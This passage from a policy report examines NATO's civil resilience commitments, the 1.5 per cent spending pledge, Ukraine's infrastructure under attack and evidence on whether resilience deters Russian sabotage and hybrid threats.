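The agency can reduce this risk by publishing its evidence of foreign involvement and leaving the argument to politicians and the media. This could also help preserve the public's high trust in official information, which the civil defence agency counts as a strength in wartime. People who suspect the authorities of managing their opinions may not believe a genuine warning.

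### What Britain could copy

In a 2026 study for the UK, RAND examines ten elements of Sweden's rebuilding of total defence, including political leadership, legal frameworks, business integration and public communication. It warns against comparing the two countries uncritically, because they differ in administrative structure, size and history. The researchers focus on how Sweden turned its ambitions into routine work, and leave aside whether Swedish culture suits resilience better than British culture. Wilton Park's *Learning from allies* also concludes that Britain cannot adopt another country's model wholesale.

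RAND's roadmap for Britain has three tiers: Swedish practices it could adapt without new legislation, others that would require institutional reform, and entirely new mechanisms that it should test in pilot projects first. This is sensible advice, but the Swedish auditors found that the civil side spent most of its first seven years waiting for money and clear responsibilities, which complicates using Sweden as a model of delivery. Britain could send out a brochure within months, but it would learn more from Sweden by first deciding which agency must keep the water running and funding that work.

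## Setting minimum standards across an alliance: NATO's resilience commitments

Britain's security depends partly on how well its allies prepare. British reinforcements heading to Estonia, for example, would need ports, railways, fuel and telephone networks in several other countries. NATO's members have therefore agreed on minimum standards for civil preparedness and, since 2025, on a target for related spending. Each government still decides how to meet them.

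### Why one member's weakness matters to the others

Armed forces own little of what they need to move and communicate. They rely on civilian transport, and NATO estimates that private companies provide over 70 per cent of the satellite communications used for defence. Undersea cables, most of them privately owned, carry about 95 per cent of transatlantic internet traffic, including military communications. When a country hosts a NATO operation, about 75 per cent of the support it provides comes from local commercial infrastructure and services.

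Suppose a brigade has to cross four countries by rail, and each country's network has a 90 per cent chance of working that week. If the failures are independent, the brigade has a 66 per cent chance of getting through. If one of the four networks has only a 50 per cent chance of working, the brigade's chance drops to 36 per cent. Making one of the three good networks perfect would raise it to just over 40 per cent, while bringing the bad one up to 90 per cent would restore it to 66 per cent. The allies therefore gain most by improving the worst network.

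Đuro Lubura, an adviser to the Croatian government, argues that national infrastructure projects should form one alliance network that can reroute energy, transport and data when part of it fails. He wants NATO to point out projects that are a low priority for one country but would solve a problem for its allies.

Common minimums also help keep attackers from turning to softer targets. An attacker that wants to keep reinforcements out of Estonia might do so just as well by disabling a port in the Netherlands. However well Estonia prepares, the fifth of the six conditions fails if the attacker can achieve the same gain more easily by attacking another member.

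### Article 3 and the cuts of the 1990s

NATO's best-known promise is Article 5 of its 1949 founding treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Under Article 3, members also commit to "maintain and develop their individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack" through self-help and mutual aid. NATO now bases its resilience policy on Article 3, although the treaty does not use the word "resilience".

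During the Cold War this work was called civil emergency planning. BST Europe (2025), a publication of the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, describes how a senior NATO committee set up planning bodies for transport, energy, communications and food in the 1950s. The alliance tested its plans in exercises such as CIVLOG 65. After the North Sea floods of 1953, it also began to coordinate disaster relief, partly to win public support. Because governments owned many railways, ports and power grids, they could easily hand these over to NATO control in a crisis.

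In the 1990s, governments and NATO cut most of this planning. Private companies took over much of the infrastructure and ran it with small stocks and just-in-time deliveries. NATO's operations moved abroad and made little use of civil preparedness at home. By 2019, according to an article published by NATO, few members had recently tested their emergency powers to take control of private resources. Foreign investors had also bought into ports, airports and telephone networks, so a government might not be able to count on using them in a crisis.

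According to Fabian and Kennedy's *Resilience and Resistance in NATO*, the countries closest to Russia were the first to start rebuilding their resilience after Russia attacked Georgia in 2008. The alliance as a whole followed after Russia annexed Crimea.

### The Warsaw commitment and its seven requirements

At their Warsaw summit in July 2016, NATO's leaders called resilience "an essential basis for credible deterrence and defence", but they were more cautious in their commitments to one another. In the text NATO published, they described civil preparedness as "above all a national responsibility", agreed to "strive" to achieve the agreed requirements, and said NATO would facilitate a member's progress "upon request". Evaluation criteria followed in 2017, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO 20/2020* (2020).

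*Seven baseline requirements*, part of a handbook from CIMIC-COE, a NATO-accredited centre for civil-military cooperation, divides each requirement into more specific aims. The table combines these aims with NATO's own descriptions.

| Baseline requirement | What a member should have |
|---|---|
| Continuity of government | Rules for succession and delegation, a protected crisis centre, and public communication that people trust |
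| Energy | Several suppliers and routes, backup systems, and plans for disruption |
| Uncontrolled movement of people | A plan for a sudden influx of more than 2 per cent of the population, and routes that keep refugees clear of troops |
| Food and water | A system for detecting contamination, alternative sources, and plans for losing staff |
| Mass casualties | Enough surgeons, transport and medical supplies, and an up-to-date record of hospital capacity |
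| Communications | Backup capacity, priority access for the authorities, and checks on parts under foreign control |
| Transport | Legal rules on who has priority in a crisis, and quick border crossings for NATO forces |

The only number in the handbook's account of the seven requirements is the third requirement's threshold of 2 per cent of the population. In a country of ten million, that requirement means planning for the arrival of more than 200,000 people.

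NATO's 2019 article presents resilience as part of deterrence by denial. The requirements contribute to denial in two ways. A railway that can carry tanks to the border helps an army stop an invasion, which lowers p, the attacker's chance of initial success. Hospitals and power stations that keep running help a government hold out after an attack, which lowers r. Hospitals and power stations matter more against an attacker that never sends troops across a border.

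Some important services are missing from the list. Zandee, van Loon and de Baedts (2025), in *NATO and the need to strengthen resilience*, report that scholars have suggested a separate requirement for digital infrastructure and say that keeping payment systems running in a war should be a priority. They also point to disinformation and doubts about whether the public could bear heavy casualties.

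### New objectives, 2021 to 2024

NATO assessed civil preparedness regularly after the Warsaw summit, but its members had not yet agreed on more specific objectives. In NATO's *Strengthened Resilience Commitment* (2021), adopted in Brussels, leaders promised a proposal for common resilience objectives to guide national goals and plans. They also promised to diversify supply chains and protect key industries from harmful economic activities. Each ally would still decide how to set and meet its own goals.

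In 2022 NATO created a Resilience Committee to replace its civil emergency planning committee. The new committee reports directly to the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main decision-making body. That year's Strategic Concept, NATO's guiding policy document, described resilience as critical to all of the alliance's core tasks. At the Madrid summit, leaders endorsed a four-year cycle for assessing national goals and plans.

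NATO set the objectives at its 2023 Vilnius summit, basing them on the gaps it found in its 2022 assessment. They correspond to the seven requirements. A year later in Washington, leaders pledged to integrate civilian planning into national and collective defence planning.

### How NATO assesses a member's energy supply

For the energy requirement, for example, the CIMIC-COE handbook sets each member five objectives. A member should have reliable energy from several suppliers and by several routes. It should have backup systems, with crisis plans and staff trained to use them. It should know the critical points in its supply chains and which other sectors would fail without power. It should ensure that everyone responding to a crisis can share information securely. Finally, it should study the effects of new technology, which might disrupt older equipment but could also provide small grids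 that run on their own.

A member that imported 80 per cent of its gas through one pipeline and had never practised restarting its electricity grid would clearly fall short on the first two objectives. A member with two pipelines and one exercise every five years would be harder to judge, because the handbook gives no minimum number of suppliers, days of stock or hours to restore power. Finland's requirement to hold five months' fuel is much easier to check.

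NATO relies on data from members' own governments to assess their resilience, and it produces a report on the alliance as a whole and reports on individual countries. It carried out its first assessment in 2016 and another in 2018, when it identified several areas that needed more resources. For the 2026 assessment, which covers the Vilnius objectives, NATO considers national self-assessments and optional government presentations.

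If a member that relies on one gas pipeline admits this weakness, NATO's civil experts can advise it and other governments can describe what they did. The member may then build a gas terminal or do nothing, and the commitments include no penalty for inaction. Zandee and colleagues note that even drawing up national resilience goals is voluntary. NATO's military planning is stricter because it holds each ally responsible for contributing to the forces the alliance needs.

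The arrangement can still be very useful to a government that wants to improve its grid, because it provides an outside opinion and a list of weaknesses to use in budget negotiations. It is least effective when a government would rather spend the money on something else.

### The 1.5 per cent pledge

NATO then set a spending target. In *The Hague Summit Declaration* (2025), leaders committed their countries to spending 5% of GDP a year on defence and security by 2035. At least 3.5% is for core defence, mainly the armed forces, and up to 1.5% is for critical infrastructure, networks, civil preparedness and resilience, innovation, and the defence industry.

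The 3.5 per cent figure is a minimum, while the 1.5 per cent figure is worded as a maximum. Governments agreed to submit annual plans for reaching the 3.5 per cent but not for the 1.5 per cent. A country could also spend its entire 1.5 per cent on arms factories and nothing on hospital generators. The allies will review the balance between the two figures in 2029.

The Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge*, published before the 2026 summit, puts 1.5 per cent at about $825 billion a year for the whole alliance, or $390 billion without the United States. NATO officials admitted in 2025 that governments had already budgeted much of this money and would only have to relabel it, according to TRT World's *What does NATO's 5 percent spending deal really mean?*. Italy, for example, wanted to count a long-planned bridge to Sicily.

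Belgium reached 1.43 per cent in its first count by including cybersecurity, infrastructure and railways. The Czech site natoaktual.cz, citing the Belga news agency, quotes informed sources saying that Belgium needed to do no more in this category. The earlier 2 per cent defence target had similar problems. RUSI writes that some allies included border security and military pensions, and BST Europe also lists fire brigades and childcare for defence staff.

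Relabelling isn't always dishonest. A bridge that can carry tanks is useful to an army whichever ministry paid for it, and countries that invested early should be able to count that investment. But an attacker's prospects change only when a country builds something new or makes better use of what it has, so a government that reaches the target by renaming its railway budget changes neither p nor r.

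The Atlantic Council article recommends rules under which the target is achievable but not already met. It also recommends counting what companies spend on protecting critical infrastructure. Companies own most of the networks, so excluding them would miss much of the relevant work. But including their spending would make the target easier to reach without extra effort by the state, so the percentage would have to be higher to have the same effect.

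#### What the 2026 summit added

NATO says senior officials launched an update of the baseline requirements in April 2026. On the first day of the Ankara summit in July, GPPi's *Strengthening Resilience Across NATO* (2026), a study produced with an institute of the consultancy PwC, called on leaders to define what counts towards the 1.5 per cent and to introduce measurable resilience profiles. The leaders did neither in NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), which mentions resilience once, alongside the industrial base, and does not mention civil preparedness or the seven requirements. They also said they were developing a shared "warfighting cloud" and adopting powerful AI models, which will make their forces more dependent on digital networks that the requirements only partly cover.

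The summit's most concrete contribution was on fuel. Allies announced €27 billion to modernise storage and distribution and to support new facilities, including pipelines, that reach the eastern part of the alliance (NATO, 2026). Two weeks later the North Atlantic Council agreed a Fuel Supply Chain Plan and approved a plan for the alliance's common funding from 2027 to 2031 (NATO, 2026). Members are planning this network together, as Lubura recommends, instead of each meeting a general standard alone. Armies on the move will benefit most, so the effect on deterrence will come mostly through p.

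### What an attacker can see

NATO introduced a dashboard that tracks its members' preparedness using national reports, intelligence and public sources. According to BST Europe, the dashboard is classified and, as of 2025, still had no quantified targets or clear assessment of how well each ally was doing. Because the dashboard is secret, good results on it do little to lower an attacker's estimate of r.

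Publishing everything would help an attacker choose targets, because naming the members that met the energy requirement would also reveal which ones did not. NATO could publish only alliance-wide results, but these would put no pressure on the least prepared governments. Finland's practice of publishing the size of its stocks but not their locations might be the best compromise.

For now, the public learns about weaknesses mainly from national sources. In December 2024, more than eight years after Warsaw, the Dutch government told parliament that resilience needed "a big extra step". An official advisory council had found the government's response to hybrid threats often reactive and fragmented. Zandee and colleagues conclude that the government had implicitly admitted it was poorly prepared. Dutch weaknesses also affect other allies, because American reinforcements would pass through the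 country. HCSS's *Assessing Europe's Resilience and Preparedness in an Era of Strategic Risks* (2025) recommends developing alternatives to the port of Rotterdam and signing contracts with civilian carriers before a crisis.

### Distance from Russia

The allies that spend the largest share of GDP on defence are mostly near Russia. *Defence Spending* (2026), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, uses NATO estimates to compare core defence spending in 2026. Lithuania is first with 5.33 per cent of GDP, followed by Estonia, Latvia and Poland. Greece, which is not near Russia, is fifth with 3.65 per cent. Ten allies spend only slightly more than 2 per cent, and Slovenia spends 1.61 per cent.

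These figures leave out the 1.5 per cent target, for which ICDS found no reported progress in NATO's official data. Estonia's prime minister says his country also meets that target already. Poland spent more than 4 per cent of GDP on defence in 2024, but BST Europe found that it had done little to integrate civil preparedness and involve society. Being close to Russia seems to encourage military spending more than civil preparedness.

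Members farther away often worry about other dangers. Southern European governments want to count disaster response, after several years of extreme weather. This is reasonable because pumps and field hospitals are as useful after a missile strike as after a flood. It would be harder to justify counting equipment that protects a region from forest fires but would play no part in a war. The uneven effort is a problem for the alliance because reinforcements for the east set out from the west.

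### Whether NATO's approach is too state-centred

NATO often calls for a "whole-of-society" approach that includes companies and citizens as well as the state. Jan Daniel and Míla O'Sullivan of the Institute of International Relations in Prague argue that the alliance still tends to treat resilience as a matter for the state and the military (their paper is summarised in the institute's *New Study Explores Societal Resilience in NATO and Ukraine*). They want preparedness to include trust, social cohesion, public services and strong civic networks, and they draw on feminist research to show that different groups are vulnerable in different ways.

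Daniel and O'Sullivan's main example is Ukraine, where volunteers, municipalities, businesses and local communities have been crucial to the resistance, alongside the army. They also warn that celebrating Ukrainian resilience can hide exhaustion and inequality. If European governments pay for higher defence spending by neglecting schools and healthcare, they may weaken the societies they want to defend.

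This criticism largely fits the seven requirements. The CIMIC-COE handbook mentions public trust, but mainly as something a government needs for people to accept its crisis measures. NATO's newer Layered Resilience Concept divides resilience into military, civil and societal layers, and Allied Command Transformation's *What Resilience Means for NATO and Why It Matters Now* (2025) describes the societal layer as underpinning the other two. But the command's own work concentrates on the military layer. It is developing a risk assessment of whether NATO's forces could keep operating through shocks and long crises, and how much they depend on civilian systems.

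A military command can be expected to study military problems, and NATO is probably the wrong body to grade its members on social cohesion. Swedish psychological defence raises the question of how far a state should try to influence its citizens' opinions, and an alliance of 32 governments would have even less standing to do so. The point about public services is easier to act on. Hospitals with spare beds would meet the fifth baseline requirement as well as satisfying Daniel and O'Sullivan, and governments could pay for them with part of the 1.5 per cent.

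### The case for flexibility

NATO's 2021 commitment lets each country set goals that suit its own institutions and legal duties, an approach NATO defends by pointing to the differences between its members. In France, an office under the prime minister runs civil preparedness, while Germany gives the task to its interior ministry and Sweden divides it among 61 agencies. A single organisational model would force many members to rebuild arrangements that work.

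GPPi calls this diversity a strategic asset because a member with a weak power grid can learn from one ally and a member with poor cyber defences from another. Guillaume Lasconjarias made a similar case in the NATO Defense College's *New Research Division Publication* (2017). He expected nations to play the main part and NATO to encourage good policy through shared experience.

Governments have good reasons to choose their own methods, but those reasons don't explain why the results are so hard to measure. A 2019 NATO article acknowledged that the requirements could be refined to make progress easier to measure and countries easier to compare. BST Europe proposes a separate planning process for resilience, with benchmarks and regular checks, modelled on the one for armed forces. It accepts that this would take time, because many of the relevant capabilities belong to companies and are harder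 to count than tanks.

EU law requires member states to hold 90 days' worth of oil. NATO cannot pass binding laws, but its members could agree on similar figures. They could decide, for example, that every major hospital must be able to run for a week without the grid, and let each government choose between fuel tanks, batteries and contracts with suppliers.

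## Evidence on whether resilience deters attackers

Even complete data on NATO members' fuel stocks and repair times would not show whether they had deterred anyone, because a government that considers an attack and drops the idea rarely says so. Historians sometimes find the reasoning in an archive, as they did with a German official's remarks about the Swiss tunnels, but they do not yet have access to Russia's current files.

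Comparing prepared countries with unprepared ones can also mislead. Finland built its shelters because it borders Russia, and it faces Russian pressure for the same reason. Prepared countries might therefore suffer more attacks than unprepared ones, even if their preparations prevent some.

A fall in attacks doesn't prove much either. Small Wars Journal (2025) reported that Russian sabotage in Europe dropped sharply in the first half of 2025, to four cases by one analyst's count. According to the article, Western countermeasures, such as expelling dozens of Russian intelligence officers, had probably helped, but this is difficult to prove. Sabotage later rose again.

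Arguments about resilience often conflate the claims that it limits damage, that it makes attackers fail, and that it deters them from trying. Anyone can check the first by measuring, for example, how long the power stays off. Judging the second requires knowing what the attacker wanted, and judging the third requires evidence about a decision inside a foreign government. There is plenty of evidence of limited damage, a fair amount of attackers failing, and very little of attackers choosing not to try.

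### Ukraine and the failed invasion plan

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the most important recent case. According to a RUSI study published that November, Russian planners expected to overrun the country in ten days and annex it by August. Instead, Russian troops withdrew from the area around Kyiv in early April, and the Ukrainian government kept working from the capital throughout.

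The army was mainly responsible for this, and RUSI gives much of the credit to its artillery. Civilians made it possible for the country to keep fighting. Railway workers evacuated millions of people under fire, and local councils and volunteers supplied troops and displaced people. Russia still occupied about a fifth of Ukraine at the end of 2025, so its retained gain is well above zero.

Russian leaders badly misjudged how Ukrainians would respond to an invasion. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that polls prepared for the FSB, Russia's security service, had found large parts of the population ready to resist. The FSB still kept telling the Kremlin that the government in Kyiv would fall quickly. Some analysts argue that Moscow might have held back if it had understood Ukraine's strength.

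That is possible, but Ukraine's strength was hard to see in advance. American officials, who had good reason to judge it accurately, also feared Kyiv would fall within days. Ukraine's law on national resistance, which organised territorial defence and preparations for resistance under occupation, took effect only on 1 January 2022, less than eight weeks before the invasion.

Russia also kept fighting for years after its mistake became obvious, which suggests that its leaders valued the objective so highly that a better estimate of r might not have deterred them. But this evidence is inconclusive, because a leader who would lose a great deal by backing down may continue a war he would not have started.

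### Attacks on Ukraine's power grid and networks

Ukraine's electricity system has come closer than any other to a full test of recovery. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into the invasion, engineers connected it to the continental European grid, which later let the country import power. In October 2022, Russia began a sustained missile and drone campaign against the system. The table combines figures from Ukrainian officials, the companies affected and the International Energy Agency (IEA).

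| Attack | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Hack of regional power companies, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Staff restored it within about six hours, working the switches by hand |
| First campaign against the grid, from October 2022 | Nearly half the energy system out of action by mid-November | Ukraine resumed electricity exports in April 2023 |
| Missile barrage, 23 November 2022 | All nuclear plants under Ukrainian control disconnected from the grid | Engineers reconnected them within about two days |
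| Hack of Kyivstar, the largest mobile operator, December 2023 | About 24 million customers lost service | Most services returned in about a week |
| Strikes on power stations, spring 2024 | About 9 gigawatts of generating capacity lost | In September the IEA still expected a shortfall of up to 6 gigawatts that winter |

In the first winter, repair crews largely kept pace with the damage. From 2024 Russia aimed more at power stations, which take far longer to rebuild than substations. After an attack in January 2026, Kyiv's mayor said about half of the city's apartment blocks had no heating and urged residents who could to leave temporarily. Without air defence, no stock of spare transformers can keep up with strikes like these.

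The World Bank and its partners estimated in February 2025 that the war in Ukraine had caused $176 billion of direct damage and that rebuilding would cost $524 billion over ten years. The attacks have not eased since. UA.News' *Number of Russia-attributed sabotage incidents in Europe rises 16%* cites a United Nations count of 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured in October 2026, 95 per cent more than in October 2025.

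Ukraine recovered well from most cyberattacks. Parliament changed the law a week before the invasion so that ministries could move their data to servers abroad, and Microsoft later credited this with keeping the government running after missiles and malware hit its computers in Ukraine. But CEPA notes that an attack on the satellite company Viasat disrupted military communications as the invasion began. The attackers needed that disruption for only a few hours, so the repairs came too late.

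The 2015 hack is the closest real case to the blackout described at the start of this report. Engineers restored power by hand the same day, but the hackers returned a year later and cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Quick recovery limited the harm both times but did not deter a second attack.

### Bombing and civilian morale

Most historical evidence on whether societies give in under attack comes from air raids on cities. In 1937 British planners feared that two months of German bombing might kill 600,000 people, and many officials expected panic. The raids of 1940 and 1941 killed about 43,000 civilians, and the British government came under no serious public pressure to make peace.

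The political scientist Robert Pape examined air campaigns from 1917 to 1991 in his book *Bombing to Win* (1996). He found that bombing civilians, or threatening to, hardly ever forced a government to give in. People under attack tended to be angrier with the enemy than with their own leaders, or too busy surviving to take part in politics. Bombing worked mainly when it wrecked the target's military plans, so that continuing the war could no longer achieve anything. Pape attributes even Japan's surrender in 1945 chiefly to its military position, because it could not stop an invasion and the Soviet Union had just entered the war.

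The Dutch surrender in May 1940 is only arguably an exception to Pape's account. It came after German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and Germany threatened to do the same to Utrecht, but German troops had already broken through the Dutch defences, so it fits the account fairly well. The case is a warning to small countries that their armies may collapse long before their people's morale does.

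Pape's findings are good evidence that attackers fail when they try to break a population's will, but air forces kept trying, so the findings are poor evidence that resilience deters attacks. British leaders, for example, had seen their own cities hold out, yet in February 1942 they ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians.

Societies with very different political systems and levels of preparation have endured bombing, which also makes it harder to credit preparation for their endurance. After the Second World War, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that morale in Germany had fallen badly but that people had kept working, partly because they lived in a police state. Shelters save lives, but it is less clear that a government needs a total defence system to prevent a revolt.

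Endurance also has limits. In surveys by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, the share of Ukrainians willing to give up territory for peace rose from 10 per cent in May 2022 to 38 per cent in December 2024. The surveys do not show how much of this change was due to blackouts rather than losses at the front or doubts about foreign support. An attacker might conclude from the trend that persistence will eventually work, even though 51 per cent still rejected any concession.

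### Sabotage in NATO countries

Electoral interference, cyberattacks and sabotage against NATO members have continued since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and sabotage increased sharply after 2022. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, keeps one of the most detailed public counts. Its 2025 paper, *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe’s Critical Infrastructure*, describes a campaign to destabilise European governments, weaken support for Ukraine and make it harder for NATO and the EU to respond.

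Trend's *Sabotáže z Ruska prudko vzrástli po celej Európe*, a Slovak article, explains how the IISS built its dataset on Russian sabotage in Europe. The IISS combined its own monitoring with data from Leiden University and from ACLED, a project that records political violence, and rated the credibility of each case. It left out fires in Lithuania, Latvia, Wales and Germany because it had no direct evidence of Russian involvement. Incidents almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, to more than 30.

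An IISS update in November 2026 found that sabotage rose 16 per cent in the 12 months to September. According to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year*, arson cases doubled from 7 to 14 and attacks with explosives increased from 4 to 11. The percentages published with these numbers imply that total recorded activity, including reconnaissance, fell slightly, from about 100 incidents to about 90. The Latvian site Jauns.lv reports that reconnaissance alone fell 49 per cent. Russia may have been using information it had already gathered, but the IISS lacks the evidence to confirm this.

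Counts vary widely with the standard of proof. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a Dutch think tank, found 151 operations since February 2022 that it could confidently attribute to Russia (The Moscow Times, *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022*, 2026). German agencies recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, including repeated sightings of unidentified drones.

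The IISS dataset contains about 14 incidents for Finland and about 13 for Sweden between January 2022 and September 2026, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua. The Nordic countries together had 42, but only three of those came in the last 12 months. These counts do not show whether resilience caused the decline. Russia may have concentrated on Germany and Poland because weapons for Ukraine pass through them, and the ships NATO has sent to patrol the Baltic since January 2025 may also have reduced the number of incidents.

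Responsibility is disputed in many of the best-known cases:

| Incident | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Migrants sent to the Polish, Lithuanian and Latvian borders, 2021 | The EU blames Belarus; CEPA also blames Russia |
| Gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, October 2023 | The anchor of a Hong Kong-flagged ship broke it; China calls this an accident |
| About 1,300 asylum seekers at Finland's eastern border, autumn 2023 | Finland blames the Russian authorities, who deny it |
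| Fires in parcels at DHL warehouses in Germany, Poland and Britain, 2024 | European authorities blame Russia, which denies it; at least 20 people charged in Lithuania and Poland |
| Two data cables in the Baltic, November 2024 | Investigators suspected a Chinese ship; Sweden could not establish intent |
| Estlink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia, December 2024 | Finland charged officers of the tanker *Eagle S*; a court dismissed the case in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction |
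| Data cable between Latvia and Sweden, January 2025 | A Swedish prosecutor concluded that it was not sabotage |
| Explosion on a Polish railway, November 2025 | Poland blames Russian intelligence and three Ukrainians it allegedly recruited |

Drones are harder still to trace. In July 2026 the IISS judged it "highly likely" that the Kremlin was behind drone flights over a dozen NATO countries and Ireland between August 2024 and February 2026, some above bases that hold nuclear weapons. Fakti.bg's *Russian sabotage in Europe up 16% in a year* reports that on 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives turned up at Leipzig airport, near a cargo aircraft used for military deliveries to Ukraine. Russia denies running any such campaign.

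The damage to Estlink 2 achieved little for whoever caused it. Repairs took about six months, but Estonia maintained its electricity supply, and the Baltic states disconnected from the Russian-controlled power grid in February 2025 as planned. Finland ended the pressure at its border by closing the crossings, which is ordinary denial, and its eastern towns lost much of their trade as a result. The pressure therefore hurt Finland even though it failed to change Finnish policy.

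The IISS reaches a similar judgement about the whole campaign. European governments still arm Ukraine and have increased their defence budgets, so Russia has failed in its main purpose. According to the Greek site Newsbomb, the institute's view is that European measures hinder Russian operations and limit their consequences but have not deterred Russia. These measures include policing and expulsions as well as resilience, so the effect of recovery cannot be isolated. Still, the most detailed public record contains no sign that preparedness has stopped sabotage.

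### The case for adding punishment

Many specialists conclude that governments must punish attackers as well as build resilience. Sørensen and Nyemann's *Going Beyond Resilience* (2018) counts 18 cases of Russian interference in elections in Europe and the United States from 2014 onwards. It finds evidence that the interference substantially affected the result in at least three: the American and Bulgarian presidential elections and a Dutch referendum on an EU agreement with Ukraine. It argues that Russia interfered regardless of how resilient its target was.

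Their list contains only elections in which Russia interfered, so it cannot measure how often resilience deterred Russia from interfering. They also do not rank the 18 targets by resilience. The cases show that resilience does not guarantee deterrence, and that the burden of interfering was low enough to make it worthwhile even with a low rate of success. The fourth of the six conditions, that each attempt must place a significant burden on the attacker, was therefore not met.

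Sørensen and Nyemann want NATO and the EU to announce which acts they will not tolerate, and to prepare punishments that hurt the attacker but stay below the level of armed conflict. They accept that a publicly stated threshold may invite attacks just below it, and rely on resilience to deal with those. CEPA also wants to combine denial with punishment, through sanctions, expulsions and cyber operations. It would have Moscow expect a painful response without knowing exactly what the West will do.

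Rusinaitė (2025), in *Turning strategy into praxis*, adds that relying on resilience alone may encourage attacks. Her study for Hybrid CoE, a centre in Helsinki that trains officials from EU and NATO countries, draws on seven tabletop exercises in which officials planned responses to hypothetical hybrid threats. It concludes that ministries should plan deterrence together, that trade ties are a poor way to restrain a large and aggressive state, and that governments rely too heavily on resilience because they want to avoid escalation. She argues that a hostile government that does not share this aim is likely to see a purely defensive policy as weakness.

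Her main historical example is Germany's energy trade with Russia, which was supposed to give both sides a reason to keep the peace. It didn't prevent the annexation of Crimea, the murder of a Chechen exile in Berlin or the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia later used gas supplies to put pressure on Germany. This is strong evidence against relying on trade, but it provides little evidence about whether the ability to recover deters attacks. The exercises are also limited evidence because nobody from the Kremlin took part. They show how Western officials plan together and what those officials think an enemy would do.

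Rusinaitė also observes, more usefully for total defence, that officials in ministries of education, culture or health usually don't think of their work as deterrence, and that governments seldom tell an adversary about it. A country may therefore build resilience for years without changing any foreign leader's estimate of r.

Punishment, the critics' remedy, also has a weak record. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals*, the IISS found that expulsions, arrests and the closure of Russian consulates had failed to stop the sabotage. After European governments expelled dozens of Russian officers in 2022, the Russian services turned to hiring local people, often online. The organisers lose very little when these recruits are arrested. Supporters of punishment may be right that Europe has never tried anything severe enough, but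 harsher measures carry risks. Woody (2026), in *On ‘NATO's lake,’ Nordic allies worry about escalation with Russia*, describes how hard it is for Sweden and Finland to counter Russia without increasing tensions further.

Rühle, then the NATO official in charge of hybrid challenges, objected in *In Defense of Deterrence* (2020) that newer theorists stretch deterrence "beyond recognition" by applying it to everything from cut cables to fake news. If deterrence has to prevent every hostile act, it is bound to fail somewhere. Listing possible sanctions does not make a credible threat, because governments may find them too costly to impose on a trading partner. He added that exercises seem to show that the milder tools do not stop a determined aggressor.

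Rühle classes stronger cyber and energy networks as deterrence by denial, but thinks deterrence is not the main reason to build them. Resilience starts from the assumption that attacks will happen, and he expected it to prove more useful than deterrence against most non-military threats. On this view, continuing sabotage is not an objection to resilience, because the policy was meant only to limit harm and help society recover. The objection applies to governments that present their generators and grain stores as a deterrent without evidence that any attacker has taken them into account.

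### A model of five countermeasures

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (Vonk, Kononova and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer model to try to compensate for the shortage of evidence. In the model, a defending state either does nothing or takes one of five measures: sharing intelligence with allies, raising cyber resilience across society, conducting offensive cyber operations, restricting foreign suppliers' access to its market, or publicly warning the attacker. An attacking state then decides whether to launch a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

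In the model, each measure has a cost and an effect on the damage an attack does. An attack costs the defender about $1 billion if it causes massive disruption, about $100 million if the defender partly contains it, and almost nothing if the defender detects it early or recovers well. The researchers took their estimates from the literature, adjusted them with the help of seven mostly junior analysts, and ran the model 1,000 times with different values.

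One version takes the chance of an attack after each measure as an input. Market restrictions were most often the best option, and societal resilience also did consistently well. Warnings and offensive operations were sometimes among the best options and sometimes among the worst, because they do little to limit the damage if the attack happens anyway.

The published inputs make the success of market restrictions hard to explain. At the average input values, restrictions cost the defender $400 million and leave about $24 million of expected damage, a total loss of about $424 million. Intelligence sharing costs $150 million and leaves about $100 million of expected damage, a total of about $250 million.

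In the other version, the attacker sees the defender's choice and attacks only if this pays:

| Defender's choice | Runs | Runs in which an attack followed |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence sharing | 712 | 15 |
| Market restrictions | 110 | 0 |
| Societal cyber resilience | 99 | 1 |
| Offensive cyber operations | 79 | 3 |
| Public warnings, or no measure | 0 | 0 |

An attack followed in only 19 of the 1,000 runs. Intelligence sharing came out best so often because it was usually the cheapest measure that was good enough. It costs half as much as societal resilience and limits damage about as well, since early warning helps the defender contain an attack.

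The model does not prove that limiting damage deters, because that result follows from its assumption that the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. Real attackers often want something else, such as a closed base or an end to arms deliveries. The attacker in this version also knows exactly how well the defender is prepared, whereas the Kremlin misjudged Ukraine in 2022. Vonk and colleagues present their work as a prototype, and its best use is to show planners which estimates matter most. One of these is how strongly the adversary responds to each measure, which governments know least about.

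### Attacks that Russia has not attempted

Critics who point to continuing sabotage may be overlooking the larger attacks that have not happened. Russia has not bombed a Finnish power station or landed troops on a Swedish island. According to Jauns.lv, the IISS had recorded no deaths or injuries in the sabotage campaign but warned that the risk was growing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects Russia to test NATO's limits and try to divide its members rather than risk a direct war. An attacker that confines itself to arson and hired amateurs may have been deterred from going further.

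The best reply to the critics is that frequent small attacks could be a side effect of successful deterrence. This has a respectable basis in theory. Snyder argued in 1965 that when both sides fear nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight at lower levels.

But the argument does not show what deterred Russia. NATO's promise of collective defence and its members' nuclear weapons are more obvious candidates than resilience measures such as Finland's grain stores, and most of the Russian army has been engaged in Ukraine. Russia may also not have been deterred at all, and a larger attack may still come. *The Russian Military Campaign Against Europe* (Glynn, 2026) argues that Russia already treats its conflict with Europe as a war, while Europe still behaves as if at peace. If so, some of the present sabotage could be preparation for a larger attack rather than a substitute for one.

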